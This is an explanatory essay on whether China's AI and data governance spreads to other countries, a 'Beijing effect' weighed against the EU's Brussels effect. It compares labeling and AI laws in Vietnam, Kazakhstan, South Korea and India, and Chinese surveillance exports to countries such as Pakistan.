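# Is there a "Beijing effect" spreading China's AI rules to other countries?

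## What is a "Beijing effect", and how does it differ from the Brussels effect?

The "Beijing effect" is the spread of China's way of governing data and artificial intelligence (AI) to other countries. The name echoes the "Brussels effect", which the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012 for the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU without coercion or treaty. Despite the similar names, the two effects work through different mechanisms. In Bradford's theory, companies carry EU rules abroad because following one strict rulebook everywhere costs them less than following several. The two scholars who developed a theory of the Beijing effect deny that Chinese rules spread this way. They instead describe governments that admire China's control over data, buy Chinese-built networks, and end up governing data in a similar way.

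### China's AI rules

China was among the first countries to regulate AI with binding rules, and it does so mainly through four sets of them. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require platforms to promote officially approved values, let users switch off personalized feeds, and curb price discrimination and the harsh scheduling of delivery workers. The rules on "deep synthesis" (the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media), in force since 2023, require providers to label content that could mislead the public and to register users under their real names. The 2023 measures on generative AI place similar duties on providers of chatbots and image generators and add duties about training data. A 2025 labeling rule requires marks on AI-made content, some visible and some hidden in the file's metadata. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Matt Sheehan,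 2023) explains that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), leads enforcement alongside the ministries for industry and public security.

The most distinctive provisions govern what content a system may generate and who must approve the system. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues, and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers of any service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator.

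In practice, a filing works as approval before launch, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese register with the British one. By November 2025 the Chinese register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations. The maker of a large model hands over keyword blocklists and test questions, and goes through rounds of testing with the CAC's local offices. The model must answer thousands of questions on sensitive topics and get at least 90% of them "correct", according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

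China has no unified national AI law for other governments to copy. It had not passed one by early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), though an official of the state planning agency had just promised to speed up the work. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, had already put comprehensive AI legislation in its work plan for the year. The legislature's standing committee committed to less. It asked others to research and draft such a law, and would review it if circumstances allowed, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The committee's session that closed on November 6 passed several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but the list in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) includes no AI law. Lawmakers did ratify the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization,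 a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai.

A country that wants to copy China's approach to AI has to choose among ministerial rules written for particular services. That makes the approach harder to copy in full than the EU's AI Act, which covers the whole field in a single statute. But it may be easier to borrow individual parts, since a tool like the filing system can be adopted on its own with little change.

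### How the Brussels effect works

Bradford's Brussels effect has two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules even where those rules do not bind them. In the de jure form, other governments write EU rules into their own law.

The usual example of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which companies can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. Facebook's conduct in 2018 shows both the law's influence outside Europe and its limits. The company first moved its non-European users' data out of the law's reach, then endorsed the GDPR as a global standard and offered compliant settings to users everywhere, though not by default. *The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021), the article that set out the theory of a Chinese counterpart, describes the episode.

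*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written while the AI Act was still a draft, describes several ways the de jure form can arise. A foreign government may use EU law as a blueprint because it expects the law to be well made. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies or reward imitation through trade rules. The de facto effect may also come first, in which case a similar law at home adds little to the burden on exporters who already comply with EU rules.

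The privacy scholar Paul Schwartz, whose objection Erie and Streinz take seriously, argued that countries adopt EU-style privacy law largely because of a worldwide consensus on data protection, which international agreements helped build, and not mainly because of companies. If he is right, some of what looks like European influence is convergence, in which countries arrive at similar rules because they face the same problem or draw on a common source. The same doubt applies to any claim that a country has copied China.

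For the de facto form Bradford gives five conditions:

- The market must be too big for companies to give up.
- The state must have the capacity to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a product which satisfies them is lawful in other places too.
- The rules must attach to something that cannot move away, such as consumers, so that a company gains nothing by relocating.
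- Splitting the product into versions for different markets must cost more than selling the strict version everywhere.

The last condition matters a lot, because a company that can cheaply make two versions will obey the strict rule only where it has to.

### Would a chatbot maker follow Chinese rules worldwide?

Suppose a Canadian company sells one chatbot in forty countries and wants to add China. Chinese law doesn't apply to what it sells in the other forty. Article 2 of the generative AI measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organizations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad to users in China breaks the rules, the CAC can call on other agencies to take "technical measures", which would include blocking it. Pi and colleagues found that the filing duty in practice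 covers all public-facing AI services in China, wherever they were developed. Chinese rules could shape the chatbot in the other forty countries only if the company chose to follow them there too, and Bradford's conditions help predict that choice.

China easily meets the market size condition. Erie and Streinz put its economy nearly level with the EU's. But a large market only attracts companies that can enter it. Article 23 of the generative AI measures makes foreign investment subject to China's separate investment rules, and when the measures were new, some companies waited months for permission to launch. Our Canadian firm may therefore decide to skip China.

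In 2021, Erie and Streinz noted the common complaint that Chinese law is good on paper but poorly implemented, which cast doubt on China's regulatory capacity. That complaint no longer fits AI well. Some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app, and a company that never filed risks fines and a forced takedown. Sheehan writes that regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but have since learned a good deal from those meetings. Pi and colleagues still question whether officials can verify everything companies submit, though this matters little to a firm that cannot launch without a filing number.

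China's strictness is harder to judge. Sheehan calls its AI rules the most extensive and burdensome in the world, but Bradford's mechanism requires that meeting the strictest rules also satisfies everyone else's, as a car that meets the tightest emissions limit also meets looser ones. Some Chinese duties work this way, such as preventing discrimination, respecting intellectual property, and labeling synthetic images. The duty to uphold Core Socialist Values does not, because dodging questions about Chinese politics doesn't help a chatbot meet any other country's requirements and makes it less useful to, say, a Brazilian user.

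Like EU rules that protect European consumers, China's measures apply to services offered to the public in its market, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its servers or headquarters. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that demand outside the regulated market also matters. A company has more reason to keep selling a non-compliant version abroad if compliance makes the product worse or more expensive and customers there are quick to leave. Chatbot users in Brazil, for example, can easily switch to a rival.

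The remaining factor is the cost of splitting the product, which can be high. Siegmann and Anderljung describe "early forking", where a rule changes something so basic that developers must make the change early on and then maintain two technology stacks in parallel. China's duties on training data could force such a fork. Companies can meet much of the rest of China's requirements with features added on top of the model, such as a keyword blocklist or a complaints portal, which they can include in one country and leave out in others. For data rules, Erie and Streinz found that the prevailing corporate strategy was already to treat China separately. Apple has at least taken the first step of complying inside China. Apple Intelligence was among the generative AI services newly filed in Shanghai in July 2026, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律* (2026).

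So the Canadian company will either build a version for China or stay out of China, and it has no reason to sell the Chinese version to Brazilians.

The answer may differ for Chinese companies. A developer in Hangzhou already has to build a compliant chatbot for its home market, and would spend extra to remove the controls for foreign customers. In 2023 Sheehan expected China's rules to "ripple out internationally as the default settings for Chinese technology exports", and gave the content controls on language models in Indonesia as an example of what they might influence. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a Beijing effect could occur through company practice if Chinese firms carried it abroad. Both were predictions about Chinese exporters, whereas Bradford's theory relies mainly on foreign firms that have a choice.

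### How far do EU rules travel?

Even the EU's influence on companies is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, examined the disclosures of 2,973 companies worldwide and found that only 13% had any formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% referred to the EU AI Act, and 47% of the companies that referred to it had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari's Euronews report on these figures, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, leads with the 47%, but those companies make up only about 3% of the sample (0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47), or some 96 companies. About 34 of them (35%) are American.

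This 3% is a rough measure of the de facto effect and could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AI Act binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, so an American firm that cites it may only be describing a legal duty. A firm can also cite the Act without following it in countries where it does not apply. The figure could be too low because companies can follow EU rules abroad without mentioning them, and because the count leaves out EU-based firms that apply the Act to their customers elsewhere. Hajdari gives no matching figure for Chinese rules, so the comparison with Beijing rests on the reasoning above.

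Companies have also begun to treat Europe a little like China. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article built on the same data, is hopeful about the Act's reach but acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by making Europe-only versions of their products. Erie and Streinz had warned that companies would do this if complying with EU rules came to cost more than they saved by selling the same product everywhere.

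In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung judged that the Brussels effect in AI would probably outweigh any "Beijing effect" or "Washington effect". They expected the United States to regulate less strictly than the EU, so American rules would add nothing abroad. They expected China to struggle to influence what companies sell elsewhere, because so many already made products specifically for the Chinese market. They saw some chance of a Beijing effect through law, with countries that share the Chinese Communist Party's regulatory goals adopting similar rules. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt EU-style AI rules, because it had often borrowed from EU law before.

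The forecast of a substantial Brussels effect looks shaky. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* lists governments, from Britain to Japan, that have declined to copy the AI Act. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concluded that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions try out rules and revise them in light of one another's experience, better than it fits Bradford's theory. The forecast's ranking of the EU ahead of China may still hold. Rejecting the EU's statute does not mean adopting China's rules, and the obstacle that Siegmann and Anderljung saw for China, the separate Chinese product, remains.

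### Erie and Streinz's theory

Legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz agree with Bradford that China is unlikely to produce its own version of the Brussels effect. Their main reason is that foreign digital companies do not want the Chinese approach to spread. They use "Beijing effect" to describe a different process, a mix of "push" from China and "pull" from receiving countries.

Erie and Streinz describe three channels. The first is emulation. Some governments copy China's approach to data because they want data sovereignty, meaning state control over data held in or crossing their territory. China promotes the idea in international bodies, but these governments often need no pressure. The second is technical standards, where Chinese companies like the telecoms maker Huawei have grown influential. Foreign firms that wouldn't choose to follow Chinese law may still adopt a common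 standard so that their equipment works with Chinese equipment. The third is infrastructure. Under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative, Chinese companies build cables, data centers and "safe city" surveillance systems in countries that badly want them, and so set the terms on which those countries go digital. Erie and Streinz think demand from other countries matters more than China's efforts to spread its approach.

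They dispute the "digital authoritarianism" thesis, popular in Western think tanks, that China exports its own system of surveillance and censorship along with its technology. They accept many of the findings in that literature but object to three of its assumptions. The first is that there is a "China model", though scholars cannot agree on what it is, and China's party-state grew out of a history that no other country shares. The second is that undemocratic governments are interchangeable, even when one is a military-dominated regime and another a one-party state. The third is that borrowing is one-way, with China in charge and the recipient copying what it receives, which their fieldwork in Pakistan did not bear out. They argue that a principle of governmental and territorial control over data does spread, and that each country turns it into law in its own way.

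A government may buy Chinese networks to gain control over its data but end up with less control, because the companies that build and run them answer in varying degrees to the Chinese party-state. Erie and Streinz therefore call data sovereignty illusory for most developing countries.

The theory explains much that Bradford's leaves out, especially why a poor country with no big exporters to China might still move toward Chinese practice. But because it counts emulation, technical standards and cables as part of the effect, it is hard to name a finding that would show the effect is absent. The theory is also about data, and Erie and Streinz first posted the article in March 2021, months before China issued its first binding AI rule. The same channels may or may not carry rules on chatbots, since a country can install a Chinese data center without adopting a policy on algorithm filing.

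### Infrastructure, or lessons

Bradford discusses China's influence at length in *Digital Empires* (2023), which describes three rival models of the digital economy: an American one driven by the market, a Chinese one driven by the state and a European one driven by rights. America's influence spreads through its private technology companies, Europe's through its regulation, and China's through the infrastructure that its companies build abroad. Bradford therefore agrees with Erie and Streinz that infrastructure is the main channel for China's influence, but she is readier than they are to describe that influence as digital authoritarianism.

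In 2023 Sheehan argued that countries which reject the content of China's AI rules can still learn from their structure. China regulated one application at a time and reused its regulatory tools. The CAC built the algorithm register for recommendation feeds, then reused it for deepfakes and chatbots, gaining expertise at each step. A disclosure requirement or model audit that serves censorship in one country can serve democratic oversight in another. In June 2026 he added an argument aimed at Washington that regulation and competitiveness can coexist, since China had imposed more than half a dozen binding AI regulations over four years and had still largely caught up with the United States. He does not claim that the rules caused China to catch up, and he advises against simply imitating them.

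Learning of this sort would be real influence, but very hard to detect. The algorithm register, for example, looks like China's most exportable tool, and Britain has one too. Pi and colleagues compare the two registers: Britain's covers tools used by public bodies, while China's covers services offered by companies. The British bodies write their own entries without needing approval, and there were roughly eighty entries by 2025. Britain launched its register in November 2021, nine months before the CAC published its first batch of approved filings, so imitation is unlikely to explain the resemblance.

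## Have other countries' AI laws copied China's?

Vietnam, Kazakhstan and South Korea have all passed general AI laws since China's first AI rules took effect in 2022, but none used China's rules as its main model. There is better evidence of Chinese influence on one narrow subject, the labeling of AI-made content. A senior Kazakh lawmaker has likened his country's labeling clause to China's, and Reuters reported that Chinese and European moves prompted India's draft rules. But resemblance alone does not show copying, because a government worried about deepfakes may well think of labels on its own.

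Four tests help to separate copying from convergence:

- Which text came first? A law cannot copy a rule that nobody had yet published, even in draft.
- Did lawmakers name their source?
- Do features found only in the supposed source reappear in the new law? A shared idea such as "label deepfakes" counts for little, while a shared oddity counts for a lot.
- Does some other source explain the new text better?

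No single test can show whether a country copied China's AI laws. China has required labels on deepfake audio and video since January 2020, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, in the newsletter ocpl. The EU adopted its AI Act, which also requires such labels, more than four years later, but that doesn't prove the EU copied China. Lawmakers' statements about their sources can also mislead, because politicians like to cite respectable models and leave out embarrassing ones.

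### Vietnam

Vietnam is one of the countries most likely to copy China's AI rules. It borders China, its Communist Party governs without opposition, and it already punishes speech against the state.

The case for copying starts with China's Cybersecurity Law, which predates its AI rules and took effect in June 2017. Vietnam's legislature passed its own Cybersecurity Law a year later. Both laws give security agencies wide powers and make companies keep some data inside the country. The timing is consistent with copying, but the storage rules differ. China's applied to operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power grids and banks. Vietnam's applied to online companies in general if they handled Vietnamese users' data, and the law also required foreign ones to open a local office. Russia had required companies to store its citizens' data in Russia since 2015, so Vietnam had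 more than one precedent.

The AI Law looks much more European. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it took effect on March 1, 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology about those of medium or high risk. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) reports that the law draws notably on the EU's AI Act. An official presenting the law to the press compared it with South Korea's and Japan's laws. Lawyers writing for the international law firm Baker McKenzie call it a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect".

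One small exception in the labeling article supports them. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act relaxes the labeling requirement for artistic works so that the label does not hamper their "display or enjoyment". According to the Baker McKenzie lawyers, Article 11 of Vietnam's law makes the same allowance for films and other creative works, in almost the same words. Their translation may have made the wording more like the EU's, but an exception this specific suggests that the drafters consulted the EU text.

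Vietnam's law resembles the EU's less in the power it gives the state. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* finds that 17 of the law's 35 articles leave details to the government. The prime minister decides which systems are high-risk. The list of prohibited acts, which includes spreading forged material that threatens national security or public order, is short and vague. The EU's longer, more exact list leaves officials less room for interpretation.

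These provisions could have come from China, but Vietnam's own legal system explains them at least as well. Le points out that Vietnamese laws usually state principles and leave the rest to decrees. Vietnam also did not need a Chinese model to punish political deepfakes. In December 2025, before the AI Law took effect, a court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in absentia to 17 years in prison, and the indictment cited deepfakes of party and government leaders.

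The most distinctive parts of China's system are also missing from these accounts of Vietnam's law. In China, services that could sway public opinion must be filed with the government, and officials test a chatbot's answers before launch. Vietnam's notification duty depends on possible harm to life, health, rights or national security, or on the chance that users will mistake AI for something else. Vietnam does require certification for some high-risk systems before use, but the EU's AI Act also has pre-market checks.

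This doesn't rule out Chinese influence. A Vietnamese official has good political reasons not to credit Beijing, and both Baker McKenzie and MediaLaws compare the law with the EU's, not China's. China's example may have made strict control of AI seem normal to Vietnamese lawmakers. But such an influence on lawmakers' attitudes would be very hard to distinguish from what a one-party state would have wanted anyway.

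### China's labeling rule

Labeling is a better place to look for copying, because China acted early and its rule has unusual details. The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 introduced two kinds of label. On March 14, 2025, the CAC and three other agencies published measures with precise instructions for both. The measures took effect on September 1 together with GB 45438-2025, which ocpl describes as China's first mandatory national standard on AI.

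AI services must add an explicit label, meaning one that people can see or hear, to content that could confuse or mislead the public. According to Bond and Ren's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, the standard requires label text on an image to be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. It allows an audio clip to carry either a spoken notice at normal speed or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short).

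Services must add an implicit label, stored in the file's metadata, to all AI-made content, whether or not it could mislead anyone. The label identifies the file as AI-made, names the company that produced it, and includes an identification number. A user can ask for an image without the explicit label, but the implicit label stays, and the company must keep a record for at least six months.

China also makes platforms check uploaded content for signs of AI and label it in one of three ways, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. If a platform finds an implicit label, meaning one in the metadata, it marks the post as AI-generated. If it finds none but the user declares that AI made the post, it marks the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI-generated. App stores must check that the AI apps they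 list can label their output, and users must declare AI content when they post it.

Enforcement is active but patchy. In a campaign that began in April 2026, the CAC removed more than 14,000 AI products for various violations, including poor labeling, according to *AI-Generated Content Labeling*, a regional survey by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia. Two months in, ocpl still found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote. Screenshots and file conversions remove the metadata, and tools for removing visible marks are easy to buy. The overseas version of Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, omits the visible label by default.

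Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires less than China's labeling rules. AI providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and those who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. Bond and Ren note that it puts no direct labeling duties on platforms, app stores or people who use AI privately. The duties took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Kovalchuk's *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026). Generators already on the market had until December 2 to add the machine-readable mark, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). China has a binding technical standard, while the European Commission has left much of the technical detail to guidelines and a voluntary code, which COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes.

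| | In force | Hidden mark | Visible or audible label | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | All AI-made content | Content that could mislead the public | AI services, platforms, app stores, users |
| South Korea | January 2026 | Optional for ordinary AI content, with a notice to users | Deepfakes | Companies that develop AI or offer it in products |
| Kazakhstan | January 2026 | Simulated people and events | Simulated people and events | Owners and possessors of AI systems |
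| India | February 2026 | AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio | The same content | Platforms, including AI services |
| Vietnam | March 2026 | AI-made audio, images and video | Content that could mislead about real people or events | AI providers and professional users |
| EU | August 2026 | AI-made audio, images, video and text | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | AI providers and professional users |

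Political closeness to Beijing does not predict which governments require labels on AI-generated content. Cambodia, one of China's closest partners in Southeast Asia, has no law on such content, and BowerGroupAsia found no labeling requirement in Cambodia's draft AI strategy. Even Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own legal system, relies on voluntary guidelines.

### Kazakhstan's labeling clause

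The clearest case of a lawmaker mentioning China comes from Kazakhstan. On September 26, 2025, two days after the lower house passed the AI bill at second reading, its chairman, Yerlan Koshanov, told a hearing that China now required social networks to label AI content. He added, "We have also made a similar requirement in our Law on Artificial Intelligence", according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Enacts AI Law, Parliament Weighs Opportunities and Risks*. Koshanov said the two rules were similar but did not say that one came from the other.

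Kazakhstan's president signed its AI law on November 17, 2025, and it took effect on January 18, 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). Most of the law resembles European rules. The official English text, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has three risk levels and bans several practices that the EU also restricts, including manipulation, social scoring and using biometric data to sort people by race or politics. The lawyers Zhanysbayeva and Ryzhkina wrote in *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"* that the draft was partly based on the EU's AI Act.

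Kazakhstan's AI bill came late enough to have drawn on Chinese rules. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reported that the bill reached the lower house on February 5, 2025. China published the final version of its 2025 measures five weeks later, but the CAC had released a draft for comment in September 2024. An undated early version of the bill on the Kazakh parliament's website required, in Article 22, a clear warning about AI output that could mislead users. Its three classes of autonomy and its list of bans match what Tengrinews described in February. The drafters could therefore have read China's draft, as well as the deep synthesis rules, which were already two years old. But a general duty to warn users could as easily have come from the EU's Act.

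The final version of the clause, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Article 21. Ensuring transparency in the use of artificial intelligence systems* (2025), is stricter. It allows people to distribute synthetic content only if it carries both a machine-readable mark and a visible or other warning, while the early version required only the warning. China's two-label rule may have inspired the change, but the EU's Article 50, which was law by 2024, also includes a machine-readable mark. The Kazakh clause is closer in scope to the EU's rule on deepfakes, since it covers content that simulates a person or an event that never happened. It has no requirement for platforms to search for unlabeled posts and no rule on label size, which are the features that would point to China.

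Some of the Kazakh law's wording may come from Russia rather than the EU or China. While the bill was in parliament, Kazakhstan's Institute of Parliamentarism recommended changing its definition of AI and cited a 2020 Russian law. Like that law, the final Kazakh definition refers to imitating human cognitive functions and achieving results comparable to human intellectual activity. Lawmakers also dropped the early version's ban on real-time biometric identification in public places. This moved the law further from the EU's, but they could have dropped an inconvenient ban without copying China.

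### South Korea and India

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, after China had released its draft labeling measures but before it published the final ones. The act took effect in January 2026. It lets companies put a machine-readable mark on ordinary AI content if they also give users a notice they can read or hear. Deepfakes must carry a label that people can recognize. The act imposes duties only on companies that develop AI or offer it in their products, so unlike China's rules, it doesn't require platforms to check for AI content or users to declare it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised at least a year of guidance before it imposes any fines.

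India is a stronger candidate for Chinese influence. Its IT ministry published draft labeling rules on October 22, 2025, about seven weeks after China's took effect. Reuters' *India cites growing risks, proposes strict rules to label AI content* (2025) reported that similar moves by the EU and China had prompted the draft. That explanation was Reuters' own, and the ministry remarks it quoted were about misinformation, election manipulation and impersonation.

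Several features of India's draft look more Chinese than European. The draft required social media companies to ask users whether an upload was AI-made and to use technical means to check. The final rules, in force since February 20, 2026, require permanent metadata and forbid platforms from letting anyone remove it. China's measures contain close equivalents of all these duties, while Article 50 of the EU AI Act puts none of them on platforms. But India already regulated online content through platforms, which can lose their protection from liability for users' posts if they break the rules. Officials extending that system to deepfakes would have put duties on platforms even without China's example.

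The draft also required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the image and an audio notice to fill the first 10% of the clip. An Indian policy researcher told Reuters that this was among the world's first attempts at a measurable standard of visibility, though China's was already in force. China's standard sets a minimum text height rather than a share of the image. On an image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, the text must be at least 50 pixels tall, and a short label of that height covers roughly 1% of the picture. India's draft would have required a label about ten times as large, such as a band 100 pixels deep across the whole image. Even if Indian officials took the idea of a numerical minimum from China, they chose a different minimum. They dropped the size requirement from the final rules, which say only that labels must be clear and prominent. A further draft, from April 2026,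 would keep the label on screen throughout a video.

So India may have borrowed a method from China, even though it is a democracy and a rival. That would fit Sheehan's argument that governments can learn from the structure of China's rules while rejecting their politics.

### African laws

European influence on African data law is well established. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 follows the GDPR closely, and at least five African countries (Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia) have joined the data protection convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU.

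For AI, companies face more pressure from European customers than from laws copied from abroad. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) compares South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, which all govern AI through a mixture of existing rules on data protection, cybersecurity, finance and corporate governance. The EU's Act can still affect their companies. If a lender in Europe relies on a credit score produced in Lagos, the Nigerian company may fall under the Act directly, or the lender's contract may require proof of testing and human oversight. Okoro and Radeljić did not look for Chinese influence, so their study cannot rule it out. But China's rules give a company in Lagos no similar reason to comply unless it serves the Chinese public.

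### How many countries have copied the EU?

The EU's AI Act also has few close imitators, so it would be unfair to fault China for having none. CEPA found that Peru stood out for its two AI laws that echo the EU's, though analysts doubted that Peru could enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed when its parliament closed in January 2025, and Brazil's had passed the Senate but lost some of its stricter provisions under pressure from industry. Norway is adopting the Act itself, as a close partner of the EU's single market. South Korea adopted the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out the outright bans, the heavy checks before launch and the fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

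CEPA attributes this mostly to the Act itself, which is complicated, came before governments had agreed on international principles, and makes companies pay for compliance before they have sold anything. The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which are among its most demanding parts, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A government that copied them now would be adopting rules that Europe has not yet tried out.

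CEPA's count leaves out Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which add to the evidence of EU influence. Neither country copied the whole EU AI Act, but both adopted its approach to risk and several of its prohibitions, and lawyers who studied each law identified the EU as a source. China has no general AI law to copy, so comparing individual provisions is fairer. China has had binding labeling rules for longer than the EU, but the strongest example of their possible influence is a set of platform duties in India, which India might have written anyway.

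## Do Chinese technology, standards and training carry China's rules abroad?

Few foreign laws borrow clearly from China's, but rules can also spread without legislation. Chinese companies sell surveillance systems and give away AI models, Chinese agencies train foreign officials, and Chinese experts help write international technical standards. Any of these could spread China's rules, but none necessarily does. When a police force buys Huawei cameras, for example, China's rules have spread only if the purchase also moves the country's laws, or the conduct of its officials and companies, closer to China's.

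### Pakistan's safe cities

If Chinese infrastructure changes any country's rules, it should change Pakistan's, because Pakistan is a close partner of Beijing and central to the Belt and Road Initiative. Erie and Streinz interviewed lawyers, activists and industry insiders there between 2017 and 2020 to see how their theory worked in practice.

The most striking Chinese projects were "safe cities", which connect street cameras and police databases to a command center. In 2016 Huawei won an $84.7 million contract for the one in Lahore, where it designed and installed some 10,000 cameras. The camera cabinets contained undisclosed WiFi transmitters. The police wanted the system for crime and traffic, but the military and intelligence services later began using such networks too. Members of civil society also said that the provincial safe-city authority used Huawei's technology to take down online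 material, a power that Pakistani law gives to the telecoms regulator. So the equipment changed what officials could do, and they apparently went beyond Pakistani law, but the law itself did not change.

China has had less influence on Pakistan's written rules. The country still had no data protection law when Erie and Streinz finished their research. A draft bill of July 2018 exempted government bodies. The 2020 draft required consent to process personal data, but waived it for any function that a law assigns to anyone. An activist in Lahore gave a local explanation, saying that the Pakistani state holds the most sensitive data, including biometric records, and does not want to be accountable for it. The exemptions would also suit a government that wanted to imitate China. Pakistan's cybercrime act of 2016 lets the regulator block content in the interest of the "glory of Islam", a ground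 that does not come from Chinese law. Rules from 2019 that let financial investigators seize devices and demand passwords came from an effort to satisfy the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering.

Pakistan's internet filter is the best evidence against the idea that China simply exports its rules. In 2012 the government asked companies to bid for a national system to block web addresses, and a court in Lahore recommended legislation like that of Islamic countries and China. Activists then persuaded five leading technology companies not to bid. Two Chinese companies and a Canadian one kept silent, and the Canadian company supplied a modified filter.

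Pakistan did eventually turn to a Chinese supplier. Its later national firewall first used technology from another Canadian company, Sandvine, but China's Geedge Networks replaced Sandvine after it pulled out in 2023, according to Amnesty International USA. JURIST's *Investigation ties foreign companies to Pakistan mass surveillance system* (2025) reports that the new firewall also contains American hardware and French software, and that German and Emirati firms supplied a separate system for intercepting phone calls. Pakistan now blocks about 650,000 web links, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. Its regulator had already blocked 900,000 addresses in 2019, before Geedge arrived. The two counts may not be comparable, but Pakistan clearly wanted to censor the internet regardless of who supplied the technology.

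Erie and Streinz call the result "congruence". The Chinese and Pakistani governments want similar control over data, and Chinese equipment makes that control easier to get. Pakistan's competing parties, assertive courts and outspoken press make it harder to copy China wholesale. But interviews in one country can't establish what Pakistan's laws would look like without Huawei.

Huawei had installed facial recognition cameras in Brazilian cities such as Campinas by the time the country's data protection law, which resembles the EU's, came into force in 2020. Huawei was also expected to bid for a contract to install such cameras in the São Paulo metro, but a court there suspended the plans before the law took effect. In 2021 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have let the project proceed. Erie and Streinz, in *Understanding China's Growing Influence in Global Data Governance*, conclude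 from episodes like this that Chinese companies will have to adapt to local rules.

### Does China export digital authoritarianism?

The opposing view is that Chinese technology spreads Chinese repression. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018), the annual internet survey of the American democracy watchdog Freedom House, described a group of countries "embracing the Chinese model of extensive censorship and automated surveillance systems". The evidence was mostly a series of cases, some of them serious. In Uganda, Huawei engineers shared an office with the police and helped them read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician who became the president's main challenger.

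Critics of the thesis point to who buys the technology. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, compiled a dataset of Chinese policing platforms abroad from company, government and media reports in four languages. The dataset included only systems that combined data from many sources for the police, so a city that had just bought Chinese cameras did not count. At least 80 countries adopted such platforms between 2008 and 2019. Countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to have one, but so were countries with high crime rates. A country's level of democracy made little difference, and adopters included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

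A planned camera system in the Philippines combined China's aims with the buyer's. During Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, the two governments agreed that Huawei and a Chinese construction company would build a system of 12,000 cameras. A Chinese state bank was to lend about 94% of the money. The Philippine government wanted to cut crime by 15%. When legislators worried about Chinese access to the data, the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would manage all of it.

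In 2020, Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence on what these systems do once they are in use. Two later studies have tried to provide some.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and similar technology from 2008 to 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The two countries differed mainly in their buyers. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy this technology from China, relative to other advanced Chinese products such as drones and robots.

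This is compatible with Greitens's finding that many democracies have at least one Chinese policing platform, because Beraja and colleagues measured something different. They found that surveillance technology goes to undemocratic countries more than China's other high-tech exports do.

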